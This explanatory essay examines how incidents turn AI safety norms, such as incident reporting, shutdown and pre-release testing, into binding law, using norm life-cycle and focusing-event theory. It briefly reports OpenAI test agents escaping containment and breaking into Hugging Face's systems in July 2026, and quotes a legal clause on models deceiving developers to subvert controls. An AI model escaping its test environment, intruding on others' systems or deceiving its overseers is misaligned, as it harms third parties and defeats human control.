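# How triggering incidents turn AI safety norms into binding law

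## Safety norms, binding law and triggering incidents

AI safety norms are shared expectations about what AI developers and the governments that oversee them should do to prevent serious harm. For example, companies are expected to test a powerful model before releasing it, and to tell a public authority when a model has done something dangerous. Researchers and campaigners proposed most of these norms, companies promised to follow some, and legislatures have since turned a few into binding law, meaning rules in a statute, regulation or treaty in force that create a legal duty.

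Accounts of how safety law develops usually give a large role to a disaster or scandal. Such an event is called a triggering incident if it changes whether, when or in what form a norm becomes binding law. AI may have had one in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing got past the company's controls, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Members of Congress introduced a bill on emergency shutdown before the end of the month. Whether the break-in counts as a triggering incident depends on what happens to such bills and on what would have happened without the break-in. Judging either requires first defining what a norm is and what makes it binding.

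### What counts as a norm

A norm is a shared standard of appropriate behaviour for a given kind of actor, whether or not any law requires it. In *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, Finnemore (2017) uses much the same definition and adds that nobody can create a norm just by announcing one. In *What Isn't a Norm?*, Jurkovich (2019) breaks definitions of this kind into an actor, an action, and a sense that the actor ought to perform it. A group must also share the expectation, in terms specific enough to identify a violator.

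Much of what people call AI norms doesn't qualify, because a norm needs someone who could violate it. "AI should be safe" names no actor, so on this account it is a moral principle. Qiu and Cheng (2026), in *Consensus and legitimation in global AI regulations*, analysed the vocabulary of forty-seven international documents on AI and found agreement on safety, fairness and a human-centred approach. They also found that drafters reach some of this agreement through nominalisation, turning verbs into nouns, which leaves the text ambiguous and hard to enforce. The phrase "the assurance of safety", for example, leaves out who must assure it, unlike "the developer shall assure safety". "Companies that train the most capable models ought to report serious incidents to the authorities" has both an actor and an action, so it is a norm if enough of the relevant people hold to it.

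Jurkovich separates norms from supererogatory standards, which cover acts that earn praise when performed but no blame when omitted. Her test is how others react to non-compliance, which is a demanding test for AI. Praise for a company that publishes an account of its own model's misbehaviour is weak evidence that disclosure is a norm. Better evidence would be a company whose reputation suffered because it kept quiet.

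An opinion is not a norm, because others need not share it. In Finnemore's example, American condemnation of commercial cyber espionage did not create a norm against it, and one began to form only when China, the United Kingdom and other G20 countries signed on. A technical standard describes how to do something, such as which fields an incident report should contain, but not whether anyone has to do it. Qiu and Cheng class industry standards as "ultra-soft law", though they add that technical expertise can give such standards strong influence where the law has gaps. A company policy commits only the firm that adopts it, and that firm can rewrite it. The policy becomes evidence of a norm only when others expect the same of every firm in that position.

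Law and norms can also diverge. Many powerful norms, such as those about what makes software good, have little or no legal standing. Some laws, meanwhile, lack a supporting norm: Jurkovich recalls that illegal film streaming in her college dormitory drew no disapproval. She also notes that the United States has ratified the UN Convention against Torture, yet 63 per cent of American respondents in a 2016 Reuters poll called torture "often" or "sometimes" justified. A statute on AI incidents would therefore not prove that engineers think it wrong to hide them. It would add the coercive power of the state and, in the distinction Jurkovich takes from Max Weber, a staff whose job is to monitor compliance.

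### Obligation, precision and delegation

Legal rules differ in how firmly they bind. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) measures the difference along three dimensions. Obligation means that a rule legally binds the actor, so others can bring legal claims over a breach. Precision means that the rule unambiguously defines the conduct it requires, authorises or forbids. Delegation means that third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and possibly make further rules. Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently.

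International agreements combine obligation, precision and delegation in different ways. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, on security and cooperation in Europe, is moderately precise, but its parties stated explicitly that it was not legally binding. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer bound its parties, but mostly in general language that urged action. The Montreal Protocol added precise rules two years later. Abbott and colleagues give obligation the most weight in ranking such arrangements, followed by delegation and then precision.

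They also use the word "soft" broadly, so that a binding treaty with vague wording and no court counts as partly soft. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, define soft law as non-binding norms, codes of conduct, principles, standards or guidelines. Their definition is more useful for AI, because the first thing to establish about any commitment is whether breaking it breaks the law. Here, soft law means written commitments without legal force. Obligation separates it from binding law, while precision and delegation largely determine how much a binding rule can do.

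More precise rules are not always more constraining. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour. Telling them to "drive slowly" may slow them down, but a speed limit of 55 will not. Precise drafting can also build in exceptions and loopholes.

Not everyone who supports a norm wants it made law. Finnemore describes a widespread view among Western governments and firms that treaty-making is too slow for cyberspace and could lock in a bad rule. The same worry applies to AI, where a definition can go out of date within a year or two. But nobody can enforce a voluntary commitment on a company that no longer wants to keep it.

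### Incident reporting, from advocacy to treaty

The reporting of serious AI incidents shows how a norm changes as it becomes binding law. The idea came from other fields, where government systems collect reports of medical complications, equipment malfunctions and near misses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on these systems and presents a similar one for AI as a way to narrow the information gap between government and industry. By then, researchers had built public databases of AI incidents from press coverage and voluntary submissions. There was still no agreement on what to report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found that some definitions include near misses, while others cover only harm that has occurred.

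A company pledge identifies the company as the actor, but the company also writes the definition, chooses what to disclose and judges its own compliance. In a September 2026 letter to the leaders of the US Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others welcomed the leading laboratories' recent voluntary transparency commitments but objected that these reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The signatories were campaigning for a statute, but their objection is surely right.

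Under a government code, someone other than the company writes the definition. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has companies report to an outside body, the EU's AI Office. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists the deadlines: two days for a disruption of operations, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Reports must cover the chain of events and its root cause, and companies must keep the records for five years. These requirements are much more precise, but a company can still decline to sign the code. The code also falls between a voluntary norm and binding law because it is backed by the EU AI Act, a statute with its own reporting duties.

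California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, according to Merken and Scarcella's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a report within 72 hours of when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that make it reasonable to think so. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A new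 office within the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and oversee compliance.

Obligation, precision and delegation are now all fairly high, but the duty mostly covers incidents that have already caused harm. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights (the files that hold what it has learned), tampering with them, or loss of control over a model counts if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. The one clause that requires no actual harm covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Sidhu and colleagues point out that New York adopted this definition. An AI system that escaped and injured nobody might well fall outside it, whereas a strict regulator might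 have been able to cover that case under a less precise definition.

Other legislatures have done less. In mid-September 2026 the United States still had no general federal duty of this kind, and Merken and Scarcella note that a company which discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) contains 105 records on serious incident reporting, of which 27 are provisions that require or recommend some form of reporting and 78 are confirmed absences of any such provision. Across the four areas in the study, Australia has 45 provisions on AI and the United Kingdom has 44, but each has only two on reporting.

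As far as published surveys show, no treaty yet creates a duty to report AI incidents. Wallach and colleagues, writing after workshops in 2023, found no comprehensive international registry of AI incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework in 2025, but it is a benchmark without legal force. A treaty would place the duty on states, which would owe it to one another and would normally have to pass their own laws to make companies report. International law requires states to perform their agreements in good faith, but most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. An AI treaty with such a clause could cover far more companies than a Californian statute but bind each of them less firmly.

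The same norm can be at different steps in different jurisdictions. In late 2026, incident reporting was law in California, a bill in Washington, and no more than a recommendation in most other places.

### The other norms at issue

Five more norms recur in the debate over AI safety law.

- Testing before release: a developer ought to examine a new model for dangerous abilities before outsiders can use it. Senator Amy Klobuchar wants companies to do so with government experts, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.
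- Outside audit: someone independent of the developer ought to check its safety practices. Two Californian laws of September 2026 regulate who may audit AI but, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, do not require developers to obtain an audit in order to do business.
- Containment of agents under test: a developer ought to keep AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant human supervision, inside the isolated environment where it tests them.
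- Shutdown: a developer ought to keep a working means of suspending or switching off its systems. A House bill of 23 July 2026 would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
- Limits on capabilities: nobody ought to build systems above a certain level of ability. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on "superintelligence", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

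Support for these varies widely. OpenAI had controls on its agents before July 2026, so it evidently accepted containment in some form. A ban on superintelligence has advocates but is far from generally accepted, and by Jurkovich's criteria it is hardly a norm yet.

### What an incident can do to a norm

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes norms as passing through emergence, cascade and internalisation. An incident could in principle affect a norm at any of these stages. It might create a norm where nobody had expected anything of the actor, speed up one already on its way into law, or change the content of the rule that legislators adopt.

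Comparing the texts and their dates helps tell these effects apart. If a draft existed before the incident, the incident did not create the norm. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) dates one federal reporting bill to 25 June 2026, about two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in cannot have created the reporting norm. The origin of the shutdown norm is less clear. The bill of 23 July followed the break-in, and *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links the two, but a bill that appears within two weeks of an event probably draws on older ideas.

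Acceleration brings a law's deadlines forward without changing its substance. Nine days after signing the two auditor laws, California's governor ordered that some of their deadlines be moved up by about a year. The order is an example of acceleration regardless of what prompted it.

Comparing successive drafts of a bill shows how its content changed. An early version of the RAISE Act tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or to $1 billion in damage, while the final version uses California's definition. Ordinary legislative bargaining can produce such a change, so new wording after an incident does not prove that the incident caused it. The change might not be an improvement either, because legislators who have just watched a computer break-in may write good rules about break-ins and neglect biological weapons.

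The main question is whether an incident is necessary for a safety norm to become binding law. A clear case of a law passed without one would count against that. A second question is whether an incident is sufficient, and a grave incident followed by no law would show that it is not. Neither term applies strictly in politics, and the likely finding is that incidents raise the chance of a law more in some conditions than in others. The third question is what must be in place beforehand. Candidates include a draft that legislators can adopt at once, a public finding about who caused the harm, and an institution with the standing to bring the parties together. This question has the most practical use, since advocates can work on a draft years ahead but cannot control when an incident happens.

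## The norm life cycle and its conditions

Most research on how norms spread between countries starts from the life cycle that Finnemore and Sikkink proposed in 1998. In this model, a norm emerges, spreads rapidly in a cascade, and finally becomes so familiar that nobody questions it. Romaniuk and Grice (2018) write in *Norm Evolution Theory and World Politics* that countless scholars have used the model, but that researchers still do not fully understand how or why norms emerge and change.

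The model concerns norms for states, so it applies most directly to treaties and to laws that many countries adopt one after another. It is also a useful baseline for judging the effect of triggering incidents, because a norm could in principle pass through all three stages without one.

### Emergence, cascade and internalisation

Norms emerge because particular people, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade a first group of governments to adopt them. The rule that armies should treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral goes back to Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and promoted the first Geneva Convention. Commanders at the time treated captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war, so Dunant and his colleagues had to convince them that protecting the wounded was compatible with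 their war aims.

New norms always meet resistance of this kind, because people already hold other norms about the same conduct. Entrepreneurs respond by framing, which means naming and describing an issue so that others see it as wrong. They may also break existing norms on purpose. Suffragettes chained themselves to fences, broke the windows of government buildings and refused to pay taxes to protest at their exclusion from politics. Finnemore and Sikkink doubt that anyone can explain such risky behaviour without appealing to empathy, altruism or commitment to an ideal. But the campaigners in the studies they review also calculate carefully how to change what other people want.

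If entrepreneurs win over enough governments, the norm reaches a tipping point and a norm cascade begins. Other governments then adopt the norm quickly, even where nobody at home is demanding it. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that the governments that already accept the norm actively socialise the rest, through diplomatic praise and censure and sometimes sanctions or material rewards. They therefore find the common comparison with contagion too passive. Campaigners and international organisations also take part. After the first Geneva Convention, for instance, the Red Cross helped states teach the new rules to their soldiers, and collected and publicised information about violations.

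Governments give in to this pressure for three reasons. Citizens judge their own government partly by what other countries think of it, so approval abroad helps leaders stay in power. Governments also want to show that they belong to a group, such as liberal or European states, whose members all follow the norm. And leaders want to think well of themselves and have others think well of them. Finnemore and Sikkink base the last two reasons on psychological experiments with individuals, and concede that generalising from individuals to states is difficult.

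Internalisation comes at the end of a norm cascade, when people take the norm for granted. Few people now discuss whether women should vote or whether slavery is useful, and this lack of discussion makes the strongest norms the hardest to study. Professional training causes much of internalisation, since doctors, soldiers and economists each learn to prioritise certain values and take them into the ministries and agencies that employ them. Repetition also turns compliance into habit.

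| Stage | Main actors | Motives | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs and the organisations they work through | Empathy, altruism, commitment to an ideal | Persuasion |
| Cascade | States, international organisations, campaign networks | Legitimacy, conformity, esteem | Socialisation |
| Internalisation | Professions and bureaucracies | People take the norm for granted | Training, repetition and habit |

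Nothing guarantees that a norm will complete the cycle, and Finnemore and Sikkink say that many never reach the tipping point.

### Organisational platforms and written rules

An entrepreneur working internationally needs an organisational platform that provides information and access to officials and the press. Some campaigners, such as Dunant, create an organisation to promote their norm. Others work inside an existing organisation, whose other purposes affect which norms they can promote. Economists at the World Bank resisted norms about fighting poverty and meeting basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. Ecologists had more success with the clean-up of the Mediterranean, partly because they persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists.

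Platforms also differ in the pressure they can apply. The World Bank has leverage over poor countries that need its money. A network of campaigners can rarely coerce a powerful state, so it has to rely on persuasion.

Before the tipping point, advocates usually need to get the norm written into specific international rules or organisations, a step Finnemore and Sikkink call institutionalisation. Written rules settle what counts as a violation, which is often disputed, and set out procedures for coordinating disapproval and sanctions. Existing rules on chemical and biological weapons helped states coordinate sanctions against Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War and run an intrusive inspection regime there.

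A cascade can start without this step. When women's suffrage began to spread rapidly, around 1930, no international rule required it. The first intergovernmental body on women's issues, the Inter-American Commission of Women, was founded only in 1928 and covered one region. Suffrage spread in Latin America, which had the commission, much as it did in places that had nothing comparable.

The suffrage case matters for AI because the cascade consisted of countries separately amending their own voting laws. A norm can therefore become binding law across much of the world without a treaty, provided that each country can act usefully alone. A country that lets women vote gains the full benefit whatever its neighbours do, but this is less true of a country that restricts dangerous AI systems.

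### Where the tipping point lies

Women's suffrage is the better documented of the two cases behind the tipping point idea. Finnemore and Sikkink date the norm's emergence from the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848. An international campaign began only in 1904, with the founding of the International Women's Suffrage Association. By 1930 twenty states had given women the vote, about one every four years since 1848. About forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years, more than two a year. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first to adopt women's suffrage, and two great powers, the United States and the United Kingdom, followed ten to twenty years later.

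The reasons for adoption also changed. *Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan, 1997) analysed 133 countries between 1890 and 1990 and found that national political factors lost influence over the century while international links gained it. Before 1930, no country adopted women's suffrage without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but afterwards countries did so without such pressure.

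Some of this spread had causes other than socialisation. In *Women & the Vote*, Teele sorts the countries that granted women suffrage by how it happened. A conqueror or colonial power imposed it in 28 per cent of them, and another 15 per cent adopted it as part of a reform that enfranchised all citizens at once. The largest group, at 44 per cent, extended the vote to women gradually, after some men already had it. Teele argues that the decision in these countries depended on whether politicians who faced competition thought women would vote for their party. Her percentages cover the whole history of suffrage, so they do not show how much of the increase between 1930 and 1950 came from imposition. Still, a rising count of adopters can combine persuasion, conquest and party advantage, and a similar count of AI statutes would need the same scrutiny.

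The second case is the campaign to ban anti-personnel landmines. Finnemore and Sikkink write that 60 states, about a third of the total, supported the ban in May 1997, and that a cascade followed in which 124 states "ratified" the Ottawa treaty in December. Support did cascade, but states signed the treaty that December rather than ratifying it, and *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (Petrova 2019) puts the count at the ceremony at 122. A signature signals that a government intends to join, but the treaty's prohibitions bind a state only after it ratifies and the treaty is in force. The treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999, after forty ratifications and about fifteen months after the signing ceremony.

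Finnemore and Sikkink conclude from these and similar cases that tipping rarely occurs before a third of all states have adopted a norm. They call this a tentative hypothesis, and the evidence for it is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests. Petrova counted supporters at successive points in the landmine campaign and in the later campaign against cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs over an area. Both times, talks in the existing UN forum stalled before Canada launched a separate process for landmines and Norway launched one for cluster munitions.

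| Point in the campaign | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process announced | 29 to 34 states (April 1996) | 30 (November 2006) |
| First conference | 50 (October 1996) | 46 (February 2007) |
| During the talks | 97 (June 1997) | 65 (May 2007), 82 (February 2008) |
| Signing ceremony | 122 (December 1997) | 94 (December 2008) |
| New signatures in the next twelve months | 8 | 10 |

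When Canada first made its plan known, 29 states supported an immediate ban. That was 15 per cent of all states, less than half of the supposed threshold of one third. Support began growing faster before it reached that threshold, from about one new state a month between August 1994 and March 1996 to about three a month over the following summer.

The cluster munitions figures fit the one-third estimate even less well. A third of all states was about 64, and the campaign passed that number in May 2007. It had gained 35 states in the six months before, but gained only 29 in the nineteen months after. The comparison is rough, because Petrova's measures change from public statements to signatures on a declaration and then on a treaty, which commits a government to more. Still, the figures give no sign that one-third was a tipping point.

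Which states adopt a norm also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink define critical states as those without which the norm's aim is compromised. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they produced landmines, whereas a country that neither made nor used them was not. Their decision in mid-1997 to support the treaty may well have helped set off the cascade. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. Cascades need some critical states but not all, since the United States refused to join the landmine treaty and the norm spread anyway.

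The critical-state test is more useful than the one-third estimate because an analyst can usually name the producers of a weapon, or the countries that host frontier developers, before a campaign begins. But Finnemore and Sikkink don't say how many critical states are enough. They also admit that scholars have no theory of why tipping occurs and no criteria for predicting where, when or how it will. Researchers can currently identify a tipping point only afterwards, from the adoption curve.

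### Which norms succeed

Finnemore and Sikkink also collect hypotheses about which norms become influential and when.

Some conditions concern the states involved. Governments that need approval should be the most willing to accept new international norms, especially when turmoil at home threatens their legitimacy or when they feel insecure about their standing abroad. Amy Gurowitz argues that Japan was more open than Germany to international norms on refugees because it was less sure of its position as a political leader. Norms should also spread more easily when prominent states promote them, because other countries tend to copy states they regard as successful. The history of women's suffrage fits this pattern in that nearly all the early leaders were Western, although the most powerful Western states adopted it late.

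Clear and specific norms should also do better than ambiguous and complex ones, and norms that have survived many challenges should do better than new ones. Norms that claim to apply to everyone should spread further than those tied to one culture. Incident reporting is the clearest of the AI norms, as the deadlines in California and New York show.

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argue that two kinds of norm spread especially well across cultures. The first forbids bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people, particularly when a short causal chain links the act to the injury, and the second demands legal equality of opportunity. This would explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded, while the temperance campaign, which many of the same people organised, failed to reach a tipping point. It might also explain why norms against smoking strengthened once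 people knew that second-hand smoke harms bystanders.

Richard Price disagrees that the nature of the harm determines whether a norm succeeds. He argues that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons, yet only they became subject to such a prohibition. His later research on landmines suggests that the type of harm does matter, since he found that campaigners used graphic images of injuries to great effect. Visible injury probably makes a norm easier to promote but does not determine which harms people campaign against.

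New norms should also spread more easily when they fit existing ones. The ban on chemical weapons benefited from their association with poison, which earlier rules had prohibited. Advocates may have to construct such a connection when it isn't obvious. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little progress while people called the practice "female circumcision", because many societies value male circumcision. They gained much more support after they renamed the practice and presented it as violence against women, which tied their campaign to established human rights norms.

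The last condition is timing. A war or a major depression can discredit the ideas people blame for it and start a search for replacements. Finnemore and Sikkink expected the end of the Cold War to do this too. They also suggest, with less evidence, that norms now spread faster because communication is quicker and international organisations offer more places to negotiate. They estimate that suffrage took eighty years to emerge, while the norm against violence against women went from emergence to cascade in under twenty.

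These conditions are a useful checklist but not yet a theory, because Finnemore and Sikkink don't rank them or say how many a norm must meet. An analyst can therefore nearly always find one that explains a success after the fact. The bodily-harm condition is the most awkward to apply to AI safety, because most of the harm these norms are meant to prevent lies in the future, and the chain from a decision about training a model to an injured person is usually long. An incident in which an AI system obviously failed and injured identifiable people would shorten that chain considerably.

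### How little the model includes about incidents

Finnemore and Sikkink mention only two kinds of event as sources of new norms, and one is a personal experience. They describe Dunant's experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 as transformative for him. The first Geneva Convention followed in 1864. In their account, the battle led to the convention through this one witness, who spent years founding an organisation and persuading governments, so Solferino is less clearly a triggering incident than it might seem. Many earlier battles had left wounded men in the field without producing a treaty.

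The other kind is a great upheaval, such as a war or a depression, which lasts for years and discredits whole systems of ideas. An accident at a single company is much smaller, and the model does not cover whether it could have a similar effect within one industry. Finnemore and Sikkink note that most histories of norms allow for chance and favourable events, but they do not build either into the model. They also do not discuss policy windows, the short periods in which a government is ready to legislate.

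Finnemore and Sikkink describe both the campaign for women's suffrage and the campaign against landmines without a single precipitating event. Landmines injured people year after year in many countries, and campaigners turned this continuing harm into a political problem. If that account is right, a binding treaty on a matter of national security came about without a triggering incident, which counts against the claim that such incidents are necessary. The evidence is only suggestive, because Finnemore and Sikkink were not looking for incidents, and a historian who searched for them might find some that affected the timing.

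### Circularity and domestic pressure

Critics often complain that research on norms is circular, with scholars inferring a norm from behaviour and then using it to explain that behaviour. Wikisum's *Finnemore and Sikkink*, a set of notes by anonymous graduate students, makes this criticism bluntly, using the phrase "gross tautology". The notes carry little authority, but the passage in question does have this problem. In it, Finnemore and Sikkink write that slavery would have been impossible unless people had believed it appropriate, and they offer no separate evidence of that belief.

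Elsewhere, "International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" separates the evidence for a norm from the conduct the norm is supposed to explain. The evidence can come from what people say, because those who break a norm feel obliged to justify themselves. The United States kept explaining why it needed landmines in South Korea. It would have had no reason to do so unless it recognised that a norm against them was forming, so the explanations are evidence of the norm even though American behaviour had not changed. This works for identifying norms, but not for the tipping point, which researchers still identify from the acceleration it is meant to explain.

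The Wikisum notes raise a second objection. Finnemore and Sikkink attribute early adoption to domestic politics and later adoption to international pressure. But domestic politics can also drive that later pressure, when voters and campaigners who won the argument in one country demand that their government press others to adopt the norm. The suffrage statistics do not rule this out. Ramirez and colleagues show that a country's international links came to matter more, as one would expect under either explanation.

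### Norms that people adapt, dispute or hollow out

Later scholars have mostly objected that the model is too neat. *Failure through Consensus Building* (Jarvis 2025) reviews the criticisms that the life cycle is linear, implicitly assumes progress, and neglects how states resist or rework a norm. Part of this is unfair, since Finnemore and Sikkink expect many norms to fail and observe that norms of racial superiority and imperialism also once had sincere promoters, but the specific criticisms are harder to dismiss.

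Amitav Acharya argued in "How Ideas Spread" (2004) that local actors rebuild a foreign norm to fit their own beliefs and practices, and that whether the norm takes hold depends on this fit. He studied the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, whose members accepted a modified form of cooperative security but resisted proposals that weakened their rule against interfering in each other's affairs. Finnemore and Sikkink partly allow for this, writing that international norms always pass through a filter of domestic structures and norms, which produces variations in how countries interpret and obey them. But they also hold that domestic influences weaken greatly once a norm is institutionalised internationally. Acharya's cases suggest that local beliefs continue to determine what countries adopt. If he is right, countries counted as having the same AI safety rule may have different ones.

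Antje Wiener and others treat disagreement about a norm's meaning as permanent. They argue that the dispute continues after governments adopt a norm, because new circumstances and crises reopen it and regional and local officials still have to put the norm into practice. Finnemore and Sikkink recognise that norm entrepreneurs' work is contested, but they expect written rules to reduce the dispute. Stimmer (2019), in *Norm Contestation in International Politics*, criticises the first generation of norm scholars for treating a norm's meaning as fixed in order to measure its influence, and the second for tending to stop once it has shown that contestation is common.

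Two governments that argue over how to apply a norm have usually both accepted it, which is one defense of the life cycle here. They may disagree about whether a particular event counts as a reportable incident while agreeing that companies should report incidents. But the effect of a binding law can depend mostly on the disputed details, as California's narrow definition of a reportable incident shows.

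Research on norm decay examines what happens after a norm appears to be established. Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann argue that a change in a norm's scope weakens it only when acceptance and compliance also fall. Jarvis thinks this test misses a slower kind of decline, and uses the responsibility to protect as his example. UN members agreed in 2005 that every state must protect its population from mass atrocities, and that other states should help it do so and be prepared to act collectively if it manifestly fails.

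Governments still regularly endorse the principle. Jarvis examined records of UN General Assembly meetings on the subject from 2009 to 2024, focusing on Brazil and China. He found that states increasingly favoured the parts that nobody opposes, such as prevention and development aid, and restricted collective action, especially after NATO's intervention in Libya in 2011. Consensus grew as the norm lost collective action, which had made it distinctive.

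Finnemore and Sikkink separate norms from behaviour, which lets a researcher notice when governments say one thing and do another, and they never claimed that a cascade is irreversible. But a researcher who located a tipping point by counting endorsements would record the responsibility to protect as a success. Such counts can mislead because a hundred governments can endorse a principle if the drafters first remove whatever some of them would refuse. The vague agreement on safety that Qiu and Cheng found in international AI documents carries the same risk.

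### Cascades against the great powers

The landmine and cluster munitions treaties spread quickly even though the United States, Russia and China opposed both. Petrova argues that great-power opposition can actually help a new norm, whereas scholars usually say that a norm needs great powers' backing or has to overcome their opposition. When campaigners and a few leading states work together, they can engineer a cascade that starts earlier than the standard model predicts. Governments join at this early point because they want to be seen as leaders and because campaigners praise them for joining. Imitation of other states and the shaming of laggards have little influence.

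The dates show how great-power opposition might have this effect. Canada announced its plan after it became clear that the existing forum, which included the major military powers, would not ban landmines completely. That failure gave a middle-sized country the chance to lead. Canada then made commitment a condition of having a say in the treaty's text. Its invitation to the first conference asked states to work for the earliest possible treaty. Norway did much the same ten years later with a declaration that committed each signatory to conclude a treaty on cluster munitions by 2008.

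Much of Petrova's account is compatible with the life cycle. Finnemore and Sikkink list praise as a tool of socialisation and esteem as a motive, and they knew that the landmine norm had spread without the United States. Petrova mainly changes the order, placing status and praise in a period that they had assigned to persuasion and domestic movements. Her evidence comes from two similar campaigns against weapons that many militaries could do without, so it is uncertain how far the method would work for a technology that governments expect to bring them great wealth or power.

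Petrova's findings expose an ambiguity in the idea of a critical state. By Finnemore and Sikkink's definition, the large military powers were critical to banning cluster munitions, because a ban that leaves out major users cannot achieve its full aim. Yet the cascade happened without them. Critical states therefore seem to matter less for whether a norm spreads than for what it accomplishes afterwards. Petrova cites a Human Rights Watch report from December 2015, seven years after the signing ceremony, on the extensive use of cluster munitions in Syria, which, like Russia, had not joined the treaty.

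## When an event opens the way to a new law

Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle does not explain why a legislature acts in one month rather than another. Political scientists who study government agendas have investigated this since the 1980s, mostly in the United States. They find that a disaster can push a subject to the top of a legislature's agenda within days. Whether a law follows depends largely on the proposals, organisations and political alliances that existed beforehand.

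### Focusing events

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, introduced the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book that drew on interviews with people in health and transport policy. He thought problems often need a push before officials notice them. The push could be a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. The CAT scanner, for instance, became a symbol of the rising cost of medical technology. Henry Dunant's experience at Solferino is close to the personal kind.

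Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, kept only the crises and disasters. His definition, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) quote in *During Disaster*, has five elements:

- Suddenness: the event comes with little or no warning, as an earthquake or a plane crash does.
- Rarity: the event is unusual enough to stand out.
- Harm: the event does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, so an accident that injures nobody can still qualify.
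- Concentration: the actual or possible harm falls on a definable place or "community of interest".
- Simultaneity: policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

In a conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), Birkland explains why he narrowed the term "focusing event" to exclude symbols and personal experiences. These do not happen at one place and time, and campaigners produce symbols constantly. A disaster has a date, a death toll and a cost, so a researcher can compare the attention a problem received before and after it. The main actors also can't schedule a disaster, as they can a protest rally. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will attract.

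The narrow definition is easier to test, but it leaves out some events that matter for AI. The release of ChatGPT, for example, was closer to one of Kingdon's symbols than to a disaster. AI accidents may also not meet the simultaneity requirement. A developer that finds dangerous behaviour in its own tests may know about it for weeks before outsiders do, and can use that time to prepare its explanation.

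### Problems, proposals and politics

Kingdon's larger theory concerns how an issue comes up for decision. Signé (2026) reviews the theory and its later revisions in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*. Kingdon pictured three streams running through government at the same time, mostly independently of one another.

In the problem stream, people compete to have conditions recognised as problems that government should solve, citing statistics, complaints about existing programmes and focusing events. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and interest groups develop proposals. The proposals that survive tend to be technically feasible, affordable and compatible with prevailing values. The politics stream consists of elections, party control, pressure from interest groups and the national mood.

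A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide. Policy entrepreneurs, people who commit time and reputation to a proposal, try to bring the three together before the window closes. Many start with a proposal and wait for a problem to attach it to.

Congress passed the USA Patriot Act soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Birkland observes that the American right had wanted many of its provisions, perhaps most, for years. The official commission on the attacks began work more than a year after them and reported in 2004, so Congress had a text ready long before it had an official account of what had gone wrong. A ready text lets a legislature act quickly, but it does not ensure that the law addresses the cause of the event.

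Kingdon was mainly interested in how issues reach the agenda, and later researchers asked why so many then fail. Nicole Herweg and colleagues divided the policy window into an agenda window, when advocates join a problem to a proposal, and a decision window, when they have to assemble a majority and get past anyone with a veto. By this account, the shutdown bill that members of the House introduced in July 2026 is evidence only of an agenda window.

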